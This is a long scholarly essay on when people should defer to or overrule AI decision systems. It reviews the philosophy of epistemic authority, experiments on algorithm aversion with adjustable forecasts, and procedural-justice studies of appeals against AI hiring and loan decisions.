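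The rule of three also holds only if the cases are independent and someone has checked each output against the truth. Three hundred scans from one machine in one hospital may share a feature that makes them easier for the software to read, in which case they are much weaker evidence than 300 independent scans. If the vendor updates the software, the error rate measured on the old version may not apply to the new one.

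A system's average accuracy also may not apply to the case at hand. Suppose a system is 95 per cent accurate overall, but 97 per cent accurate on ordinary cases and 77 per cent accurate on the one case in ten that is unusual. Based on the average, the operator with a ratio of 17 should never overrule the system, because the odds that an output is correct are 19 to 1. But in unusual cases the odds are only about 3 to 1. If she spots errors as well in those cases as in ordinary ones, overruling raises accuracy there from 77 to 86 per cent. The best policy lets her overrule only in unusual cases, which a blanket ban would prevent.

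*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises the same difficulty for the rule that, when a human and an AI disagree, the more reliable one should prevail. The AI may be more reliable than the doctor across all patients but less reliable for patients with a rare disease, so the answer depends on how narrowly one groups the cases. If the groups are very narrow, each contains too few past cases to estimate reliability.

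### Errors that nobody sees

Some records leave out the cases needed to judge a system's accuracy. Suppose a lender's score approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 400. Of the 600, 570 repay, so the score was right about 95 per cent of the people it approved. The lender can't tell how many of the other 400 would have repaid, because they never got loans. If all of them would have defaulted, the score's overall accuracy is 97 per cent. If all of them would have repaid, it is 57 per cent. More years of the same data would not narrow this range, because the lender would still not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

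A system's errors can be hard to detect when its output determines what anyone can observe afterwards. If a fraud score stops an honest claimant's payments and she gives up, she may leave the same trace in the agency's files as a fraudster who gives up. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their predictions don't affect whether it rains.

A ban on overruling makes such errors harder to find. If loan officers may approve some applicants who were rejected because of their scores, and many of them repay, the lender learns that it is rejecting good customers. This evidence is biased, because the officers will pick the most promising cases. A lender could get an unbiased estimate by approving a small random sample of the rejected applicants and accepting that some will default. This would work even if no officer could overrule the score. But an organisation that has banned overruling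 because it is confident in the score may see little reason to accept the losses from such a test.

Users may also lack the everyday signs that something is wrong. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people can question a human expert who hesitates or contradicts himself, whereas AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. The claim about AI is too sweeping, since many risk scores come with a probability and a chatbot can be made to express doubt. But these are also outputs of the system, so users need to check them too.

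### Looking inside or checking from outside

If the record is thin or one-sided, people may reasonably ask to see how the system works. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines this demand as a transparency standard, under which a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and she has reason to think that explanation is accurate. For example, a program called LIME can show which symptoms counted towards a computer's diagnosis of flu, such as sneezing and headache, and which counted against it, such as a lack of fatigue.

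Durán defends a rival view called computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) develops for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. Nobody has to inspect the algorithm's inner workings, because the evidence of its reliability comes from technical tests, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, and other experts' scrutiny of its outputs.

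Durán and Pozzi illustrate the role of scrutiny with BenevolentAI, software that searched biomedical data and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the suggestion then advised caution for those patients. Durán and Pozzi regard this dispute as part of the output's eventual justification. If so, computational reliabilism offers weaker support for relying on systems nobody may contradict than it first appears to. The theory does not require such systems to explain their outputs, but making those outputs binding removes one of the theory's sources of evidence.

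Durán and Pozzi object to transparency because the explanation usually comes from another program, which might itself be biased or leave something out. Checking that program with a third raises the same problem. Even an accurate explanation may not show whether the output is right. In one example, a classifier labelled a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and people with large gains rarely have low incomes. A report on the classifier showed that his marital status, relationship and education had weighed most, and that his country of origin was not among the main factors. This answers a suspicion of discrimination but doesn't show that his income is low.

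Still, the report shows the man what to dispute if his file has his education wrong, which an accuracy figure cannot do. Transparency may be more useful for finding particular errors, and so for raising *h* relative to *f*, than for establishing how accurate a system is. But it doesn't do so automatically. In the hotel review experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people were better at choosing when to follow the AI if they were given its accuracy than if they saw a heat map of the words behind its answer.

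Computational reliabilism has trouble with rare but grave failures. A cancer classifier that misses one patient's cancer still gives true outputs most of the time, so it counts as reliable. Whether doctors should keep using it depends on how much harm such an error does, which the share of true outputs doesn't measure. Durán and Pozzi also worry that people seldom have many indicators of reliability and so give too much weight to the few they have. For example, a hospital may have only the vendor's accuracy figure to go on.

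The theory also has to explain why accuracy isn't enough. Durán tests it on a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán denies that facial features can justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is. That is surely correct, but it doesn't follow from the definition alone, since the network was right most of the time on its test. Durán has to add that a reliable algorithm must meet scientific standards, and a claimant or caseworker is no more able to judge whether it does than to read the code.

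The theory fits science better than it fits a benefits office. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that the understanding astronomers gain from machine learning rests on existing models that are not opaque. An agency scoring claims for fraud may have no comparable model of who commits it. The theory also offers limited help to the person deciding, because it makes justification depend on whether the algorithm is in fact reliable. If two patients see the same score but only one score comes from a reliable algorithm, only that patient can be justified in believing it, and neither patient can tell whether hers is the reliable one.

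### Should the system's word replace one's own reasons?

A user who has good grounds for thinking that a system is more accurate than she is still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Philosophers have debated this question for human experts, starting from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of laws and commands. On that account, which McMyler (2014) sets out in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, the normal way to show that someone has authority over people is to show that they will act better on the reasons that apply to them if they follow the authority's directives than if they weigh those reasons themselves. A directive then replaces some of their own reasons rather than adding to them. Linda Zagzebski extends this "preemption" to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for and against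 believing it.

Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose a fraud score is right 90 per cent of the time, a caseworker is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 26 claims in 100, and the score is right on about 18 of these and the caseworker on about 8. If she always sides with the score, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she gives her own view some weight by siding with the score in only half of the disagreements, chosen without any insight into which of them is right, her accuracy falls to 85 per cent.

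The critics reply that she can use her certainty to decide when to overrule the score. Suppose she feels certain in only 4 of the 26 disagreements, and is right in 3 of those. If she overrules the score in those 4 and follows it otherwise, her accuracy is 92 per cent, which is higher than the score's. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives an example of how an inferior judge can have an insight that the better judge lacks. The philosopher Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, ordered a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. The instructor knew the route by heart, but it seems he hadn't heard Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

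Defenders of preemption can answer that the score is no longer an authority for the caseworker where she reliably spots its mistakes. Constantin and Grundmann say something similar about an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing may trust her eyes, because the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would apparently lose her authority on the question even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. Both sides would still let the caseworker overrule the score in the 4 cases, but they disagree about whether she should give any weight to her own reasons in the other 22.

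The critics have the stronger argument here. Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's word and a good reason of one's own can together support a belief more strongly than the authority's word alone. In the fraud example, a caseworker who sets her own view aside should be 90 per cent confident in every output. If she uses her view, she should be 97 per cent confident when she agrees with the score and 69 per cent when she disagrees. She sides with the score either way, but when she disagrees, a 31 per cent chance of wrongly stopping someone's rent money is a good reason to look at the file again. This benefit depends on her having evidence that isn't already reflected in the score. Her agreement adds little if she and the score are both relying on the same undeclared bank account.

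Jennifer Lackey objects that people who grew up among extremists may sincerely judge their leaders to be the best guides to the truth, and if the leaders' word replaces all their other reasons, they have nothing left to correct the mistake with. Thomas Grundmann replies that laypeople can still notice when an authority contradicts itself, when other authorities disagree, or when its claims conflict with another discipline. Jäger accepts that such evidence sometimes helps but notes that it may not exist in a thoroughly corrupted community. An employee whose only information about a score comes from the vendor and from managers who chose it faces a milder version of this problem.

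Arnon Keren defends preemption by appeal to trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, which someone has not done if she still weighs her own reasons as a precaution. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren has not shown when it is rational to lower one's guard completely. Jäger is mainly concerned with understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong and would be disappointed if they just replaced it with the teacher's conclusion. Such understanding matters for a trainee doctor using a diagnostic system, and much less for a clerk who only needs the right answer.

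Lange applies the critics' view to AI. A user should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but not if the question lies outside the domain in which the system was tested, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or she has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange thinks this also keeps experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. The list is sensible, but it doesn't say how strong the evidence must be. If the system is 99 per cent accurate, a reason that it "plausibly" overlooked will usually not justify overruling it. The user would do better to become less confident in the system's answer when she has such reasons, and to overrule it only when they outweigh its record of accuracy.

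A rule that forbids overruling can stop a caseworker from acting on those reasons, but it can't give her grounds to drop them. McMyler argues that authority in Raz's sense works through acts, such as orders, that people perform to give others new reasons, and that merely holding a belief isn't such an act. By the same argument, the agency's instruction to apply a fraud score is an order, but the score itself is not. The instruction may give a caseworker a good reason to stop a claim she thinks is honest, provided that caseworkers as a group do better by complying, but it gives her no reason to believe that the claimant is committing fraud.

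## Are people more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust?

People sometimes refuse to use a system that would do better than they can. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people earned money for accurate forecasts and had to choose between using only an algorithm's forecasts and using only their own. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had first seen it make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were much less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecasts.

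One explanation is that people expect an algorithm to keep making mistakes but think a human might avoid them. If so, they may accept an imperfect algorithm when they can correct it. The same three researchers tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), published in *Management Science* in 2018.

### Three experiments on adjustable forecasts

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a national maths test. Ranks were in percentiles, so a student at the 70th percentile had outscored 70 per cent of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accurate estimates. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers truthfully told everyone that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles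 on average.

One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they could not change, and only 32 per cent chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students, and 73 per cent chose it. In a third, they could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 per cent chose it. The two groups that could adjust the model also forecast more accurately and earned more than the first group. They did better because more of them used the model, not because they were better at judging students. People who forecast without the model made much larger errors.

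A fourth group did not choose whether to use the model. They saw each of its forecasts and could then enter any number. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. They too were more accurate than the group with the fixed model.

The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47 per cent chose the model, compared with 71, 71 and 68 per cent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. The differences between the last three figures could be due to chance, although Dietvorst and colleagues don't rule out a slight effect of the limit's size, and they didn't test limits below 2 or above 10. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to,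 and those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by 1.3.

An adjustment of 2 percentiles is worth very little. Even someone who knew every student's true result could use it to cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5, adding about four cents to a bonus of at most 50 cents. With a limit of 10, the same person could cut the error by roughly 8 percentiles, assuming the model's errors follow a bell curve. That is about four times the reduction, but hardly any more people chose to use the model when they had the larger limit.

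This result is relevant to the CSIRO interviewee's remark about the choice to disagree. If people wanted that choice mainly because it leaves them with less to lose, the limit of 2 percentiles should have attracted far fewer users than the limit of 10, since the smaller limit left people almost as exposed to the model's errors as no adjustment at all. They may have overestimated how much adjusting would help them, or they may have just disliked having no say.

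### Satisfaction and later choices

The third experiment comes closest to the situation the interviewee described, because it forced some people to use the model. It had 818 participants and two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half the participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and a quarter could adjust them freely. The people who couldn't adjust the forecasts were clearly less satisfied with the process. They were also slightly less confident that it had performed well, but that difference could be due to chance. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely.

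Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Over 80 per cent of each group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30 per cent chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to accept it. Those who had been able to adjust the model also rated it more highly relative to themselves. Having some control thus seems to have made people more willing to use the model unadjusted. But Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. People in the forced group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how badly they would have done.

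Being able to adjust the model's forecasts did not make people more accurate. In the first round, people who could adjust freely did worse than those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while those with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model. Results were similar in the second round, where average errors were 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted within the limit, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own method in that round, so some of the differences may be due to differences between the people who chose each one.

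In an earlier draft of their paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey describe an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers. Letting people overrule half the forecasts raised use of the model from 47 to 77 per cent, but that group was no more accurate than the group with the fixed model, partly because its members made large changes. The researchers also report in the draft that people with control reacted less harshly to news of their errors. They left this claim out of the published paper because participants had read about two other forecasting methods before giving their second ratings, which could have affected their answers.

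People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment, participants were offered forecasts from either a model or another person, with the same stated average error. Allowing a 5-percentile adjustment raised use of the model from 46 to 69 per cent and use of the person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem to dislike committing themselves in advance to judgements other than their own, whether these come from a model or a person.

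### A replication, and a test of transparency

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task and registered their plan in advance. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The hourly average was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. The share of people who chose the model was 51.1 per cent when they had to take its predictions unchanged and 73.9 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. This rise of 23 percentage points matches the earlier online result almost exactly.

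Half the participants also saw graphs of how the model worked, such as a curve of how predicted demand changed with temperature. Among participants who could choose, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, perhaps even one of 10 points or more. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, so they may not have studied them. But a field experiment at the fashion group Tapestry also suggests that being able to understand a model does not make people more willing to use it. According to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, staff who decided how much stock to send to each shop were less averse to a model they could not interpret than to one they could.

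Only 68 of the 280 participants predicted bicycle rentals better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues infer that seeing the predictions helped people find and correct the model's weaknesses. That is probably true of some, but luck could explain many of these successes. Someone who made small random changes to 20 predictions would beat the model nearly half the time, because small changes are almost as likely to help as to hurt. On average, people who saw every prediction and could change it freely were off by 100 bicycles, which is worse than the model's usual 80 but much better than the 128 in the group with the fixed model.

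### Control over how the model is built

People could also have a say in how a model is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, distinguish control over the outcome, such as adjusting a forecast, from control over the process, such as choosing the model's input information or learning method. Letting people choose the learning method reduced aversion, but letting them choose the information did not. Giving people both outcome and process control worked no better than giving them one. The study only partly replicated the earlier finding on outcome control, so the effect may be less reliable than the bicycle study suggests.

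The review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence that users who can control the process by choosing the model are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments to its forecasts afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst.

### Are people averse to algorithms at all?

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, which seems to contradict the work on aversion. The conflict arises partly because the experiments on adjustable forecasts had people choose between a model's forecasts and their own, and people tend to give their own opinions too much weight. Someone who rejects the model may be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms.

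Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, avoided this problem by having 292 people choose between a model and another person. They used the same student forecasts and told participants that both sources were equally accurate. When people had to accept the chosen source's prediction, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust the prediction, that figure rose by 7 percentage points. Being able to adjust the prediction still made the model more attractive, but by much less than in the experiments where the alternative was people's own judgement.

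MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a slight overall preference for humans, of 0.15 standard deviations. This means that if one person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same job, the human would get the better rating about 54 per cent of the time. The preference for humans has been shrinking over the years, and it was weaker for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT than for specialised ones.

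Li and colleagues found that close user involvement in the system's work made no difference to acceptance. Their measure of involvement may hide an effect of adjustment, because it counts supplying data and answering a system's questions as well as adjusting its output. They also found that people were clearly less willing to accept AI that acts by itself than AI that gives advice they can ignore. This comparison is closer to a test of the power to overrule, and its result agrees with the experiments.

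Even when people can choose whether to follow an AI's advice, they often reject it. In an aircraft identification task described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and people at the US Military Academy both rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time.

### Can a token adjustment buy acceptance?

These experiments show that people are more willing to rely on a model when they have some control over its output. They provide no evidence that this control makes the model more trustworthy. Allowing adjustments of up to 2 percentiles raised uptake by 21 points but barely changed the model's errors. An organisation with a poor system could allow adjustments of that size and expect more people to accept it.

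Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to anyone with a fraud score of 70 or more, and lets caseworkers move each score by up to 2 points. A caseworker can then rescue a claimant who scores 71, but not one who scores 85, however strong the evidence of honesty. If caseworkers react like the participants in these experiments, they will be more content with the score than if they couldn't touch it. The claimant with 85 gains nothing from their contentment. (Her own reaction to the decision is a separate matter, since these experiments studied only the people making forecasts.)

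O'Neill's sock shop earns trust by accepting returns, which would be expensive if the socks were bad. Letting users make a tiny adjustment is easy even for the maker of a bad model, so it is no evidence of quality. Other ways of raising acceptance have the same weakness. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and recommend further tests of whether it helps to tell people how many others found an algorithm useful. But people could find a bad algorithm useful, especially if they never see its errors.

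Control can also give people misplaced confidence. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust the predictions rated their confidence in what they submitted at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not. Yet their average error was slightly larger, at 18.0 percentiles rather than 17.4. They were also a little less likely to change the predictions that were furthest from the truth. This is only weak evidence of carelessness, because the largest errors probably concerned students whose results nobody could have guessed from the profile. The experiment was a forecasting game played mostly by students, so it can't show how well professionals overrule systems at work.

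Defenders of adjustable systems can reply that getting people to use a better forecaster improves results, even if they make some of its forecasts worse. Figures from Dietvorst and colleagues allow a rough check. If the model is off by 18.2 percentiles, people on their own are off by 24.5, and 47 per cent of people use the fixed model, the average error across everyone is 21.5. If allowing adjustments raises use to 70 per cent, the average falls as long as people using the adjustable model are off by less than about 20.3. People who adjusted within the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.9, which brings the overall average down to 19.9. People who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, so the same level of use would bring almost no gain. A tight limit can therefore serve an honest purpose, and it need not deceive anyone, since participants in these experiments knew exactly how much they could change.

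The reply is convincing where people would otherwise ignore a model that is better than they are. It is weaker where an organisation can require them to use the model, because the adjusted forecasts then have to be compared with the model's own. It fails if the model is worse than the people. With a model that is off by 30 percentiles, the same rise in use would increase the average error from about 27 to about 28. The main experiments all used models that forecast better than most participants, and the researchers told participants how large the models' errors were, so no participant had to decide whether to use a system of unknown quality, as caseworkers and nurses often do.

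Dietvorst and colleagues warn managers that employees who have to use a model's forecasts unchanged may become dissatisfied or push for a change. If the model is good, letting employees adjust its forecasts slightly avoids that trouble with little downside. But managers need to hear complaints about a bad model, and the chance to make small adjustments may keep employees from complaining.

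## Do people accept AI decisions about them that they cannot appeal?

The people in those forecasting experiments used a model to judge something else, such as students or demand for bicycles. Job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants are judged by the system themselves. They have no forecast to adjust, and often they can disagree only by appealing afterwards. Long before employers used AI, psychologists who researched procedural justice were studying how the way a decision is made affects whether people think it is fair. Whether people accept or resent a decision that goes against them may depend on whether they consider the procedure fair.

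Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends more on whether it seems fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure. A claimant who loses an appeal will probably still be unhappy about the money, but she may think better of the agency than if it had refused to hear her.

### Why people want a say

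John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose 1975 book helped to found the field, thought people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome. On this account, a claimant values an appeal because it could correct a mistake. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later proposed that people also want a say because an official who listens to them shows that their views count.

In an experiment published in 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some could comment only afterwards, and some could not comment. Students who commented afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who could not comment did, even though their comments came too late to change anything. Those who commented beforehand thought it was fairer still, so both explanations may be partly right.

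People may also value a say that they don't use. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students found the procedure, but actually speaking did not. A right of appeal could therefore matter to people who never appeal. This fits either explanation, since an unused right of appeal is also insurance against mistakes.

### Job seekers choosing between hiring systems

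If people want appeals to correct errors, they should want them more when a system makes more errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this prediction in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the United States.

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between options with randomly mixed features. Each job seeker saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which one in each pair they would prefer to evaluate them. In one pair, the first system left the decision to the AI alone and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, while the second had a human decide on the AI's suggestion but wrongly rejected 30 per cent. The systems also differed in whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out to a human evaluator, an appeal to a human reviewer and an independent audit for bias. Because the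 researchers randomised all six features separately, they could estimate the effect of each by comparing how often people chose systems with and without it. For example, people chose systems with an appeal 57.9 per cent of the time and systems without one 42.3 per cent, a difference of 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
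|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Having a human make the decision mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. The audit mattered least, perhaps because it checks for unfairness between groups and doesn't give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the decision. These figures average over strong and weak preferences, so they don't show what share of people wanted each feature.

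### Did appeals matter more when the system made more errors?

The value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. It was 0.1 percentage points higher at a wrongful rejection rate of 30 per cent than at 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points would be negligible, and checked whether the whole range of plausible values fell within that limit. For appeals, the range ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 2.2. The opt-out and the audit also passed the test.

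A rough calculation shows how far this is from what the error-correction account predicts. Each percentage point off the rate of wrongful rejections raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. Suppose applicants expected appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal would then rescue 5 in 100 qualified applicants at the lower error rate and 15 in 100 at the higher one, so it should have added about 7 points in the first case and 21 in the second. In fact it added about 15 in both. At the lower rate, even an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection should have added only about 14. (The sum is only a guide, because the effects of different features aren't exact exchange rates and nobody tested error rates below 10 per cent.)

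The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want appeals only to correct errors, but it doesn't show that they want respect. People comparing two lists of six features may count each system's advantages without considering how one feature affects another. They would then value appeals equally at every error rate, even if they wanted them only to correct errors. Wang and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as applicants doubting that appeals work at an employer whose system makes many mistakes.

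Self-interest could also lead people to value an appeal equally whatever the system's error rate. An appeal gives every rejected applicant another chance, including those the system was right to reject. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger general desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. An applicant who hopes to persuade a reviewer has little reason to care how often the system is wrong about other people.

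The results for human involvement differed somewhat from those for appeals. Human involvement added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20 per cent and 23.9 points at 30 per cent. The drop at 30 per cent was too large to pass the equivalence test, but if people valued human involvement because it corrects errors, the effect should have grown with the error rate. The drop also wasn't significant in a second standard statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people care less about human involvement when errors are common.

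Applicants slightly preferred a human who made the decision using the AI's suggestions to a human who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. Only the first human can accept someone the AI would wrongly reject, yet the preference did not grow with the error rate. In the main analysis, an appeal was worth 2.5 points more when a human was already involved, although it might seem most useful when no human has looked at the application. This difference, too, was not significant in the second model. The opt-out was worth the same with or without a human.

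### What stated choices leave out

The job seekers were choosing between imaginary employers, and they could not reject both systems. They did not have to spend time on an appeal or risk losing it, as they would with a real one. Wang and colleagues told them that an appeal was available but not how well it worked. People recruited through an online research platform may differ from other job seekers, although participants who had already been evaluated by AI valued human involvement about as much as the other participants did.

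A preference for one system over another also doesn't show what people will put up with. On a five-point scale, the job seekers' average rating was 3.24 for their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but 2.85 for the employers' right to decide this way. About 8 per cent doubted that right but still intended to apply. An employer that stopped allowing appeals might therefore get almost as many applications as before, especially if applicants needed the work.

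### A rejected loan

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people each read one version of a story about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. In some versions Kim could not appeal, in some she could object and send more information to the same system, and in others she could ask a new human reviewer to decide again. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

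Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and there was no clear difference between them. This is a little surprising, because earlier research on human decisions found that people think an appeal is fairer if someone new hears it (summarised in Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2020, in *Fair and Responsible AI*). Appeals also made about as much difference for the holiday loan as for the house loan. If people valued appeals only for preventing serious mistakes, appeals would probably matter more for the house loan. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

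Appeals affected the procedural fairness scores partly because one of the seven questions asked whether the decision could be corrected, and the answers to that question changed most. But people also thought Kim had more of a voice when she could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated her voice −1.84 on average without an appeal, −0.81 if she could object with new information and −0.65 if a new reviewer would decide. The negative scores suggest that even with an appeal, most people did not think Kim had much of a say. Some wanted her to be able to discuss the case with a person rather than submit an objection and wait.

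The employee who checked uncertain cases had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. Human involvement had a large effect in the hiring study, but there a human made the final decision, while the bank's employee saw only cases that the algorithm passed on. The job seekers also compared systems side by side, whereas each reader of Kim's story saw one procedure and may not have thought about the alternatives. With or without the employee, many readers asked for more human involvement. Others liked the speed of an automated decision or thought it would avoid human prejudice.

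Other evidence on appeals is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made people think the process was fairer. They also cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, in which people compared several ways of reviewing a rejected loan application. People preferred a review that accepted new information, because they felt it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. Applicants may therefore care less about having a human reviewer than about getting a quick review that considers new information.

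### Changing an outcome together

In most of these studies, people imagined the decision, but *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a small real one. In a laboratory, 71 people in 23 groups used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Participants entered how much they wanted each item, and the algorithm proposed a division. They rated the division's fairness, then rated it again after seeing an explanation and everyone's preferences. Finally, each group could try other divisions, discuss them and change the result.

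On average, participants rated their own share 5.4 out of 7 at first, 5.2 after the explanation and 6.0 after the chance to change the result. Only 22 per cent of the groups changed anything, so ratings rose even in groups that kept the algorithm's division. One reason was that people who tried to improve the division often found they couldn't. One participant said that trying to change it "makes you even more solid about admitting the result".

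This suggests that a chance to disagree can have a value that neither of the classic accounts captures. It lets people test a decision for themselves, which gives them evidence about whether it was good. Explaining the decision did this less well. The explanation reassured some people, but others learned from it that they had received less than the rest of the group, when they could do nothing about it.

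The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about appeals. Every group went through the stages in the same order, and the chance to change the result came with a conversation. Participants said that hearing other people's reasons made the division feel fairer, so the conversation may have mattered more than control over the result. Participants also had much more power than a job applicant who asks an employer to reconsider, because the group could agree on a new division without appealing to an authority.

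Higher ratings also don't prove that the division was fair. After seeing how their own inputs had shaped the result, some participants stopped blaming the algorithm and blamed themselves. That was reasonable if they had entered the wrong preferences, but an organisation could use this effect to shift responsibility for a badly designed system onto the people it harms.

### Does accuracy still matter?

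Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found in two experiments that ordinary people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Giving the parties a hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap. But people seemed to rate human judges as fairer more because they believed those judges were accurate and considered cases thoroughly than because they doubted that an AI could hear a party.

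The same beliefs may have influenced the results of the hiring study. Its participants read each system's rate of wrongful rejections, so in principle a human decision-maker could not make the system more accurate than stated. Human involvement still added about 27 points on average. Either people wanted a human for reasons other than accuracy, or they didn't fully believe the figures and took a human's presence as a sign that the system was more accurate than stated. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the second is quite plausible for people used to doubting what employers say about their own procedures.

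### Is it irrational to want an appeal that doesn't improve accuracy?

An appeal can make decisions less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them are qualified. A system wrongly rejects 20 of the 200 and wrongly passes 40 of the other 800, so 94 per cent of its decisions are correct. Everyone it rejects then appeals. The reviewer passes half of the 20 qualified applicants, but also 5 per cent of the 760 unqualified ones. This corrects 10 errors and adds 38, so accuracy falls to 91.2 per cent. An employer who cares only about accuracy should abolish the appeal or find a better reviewer.

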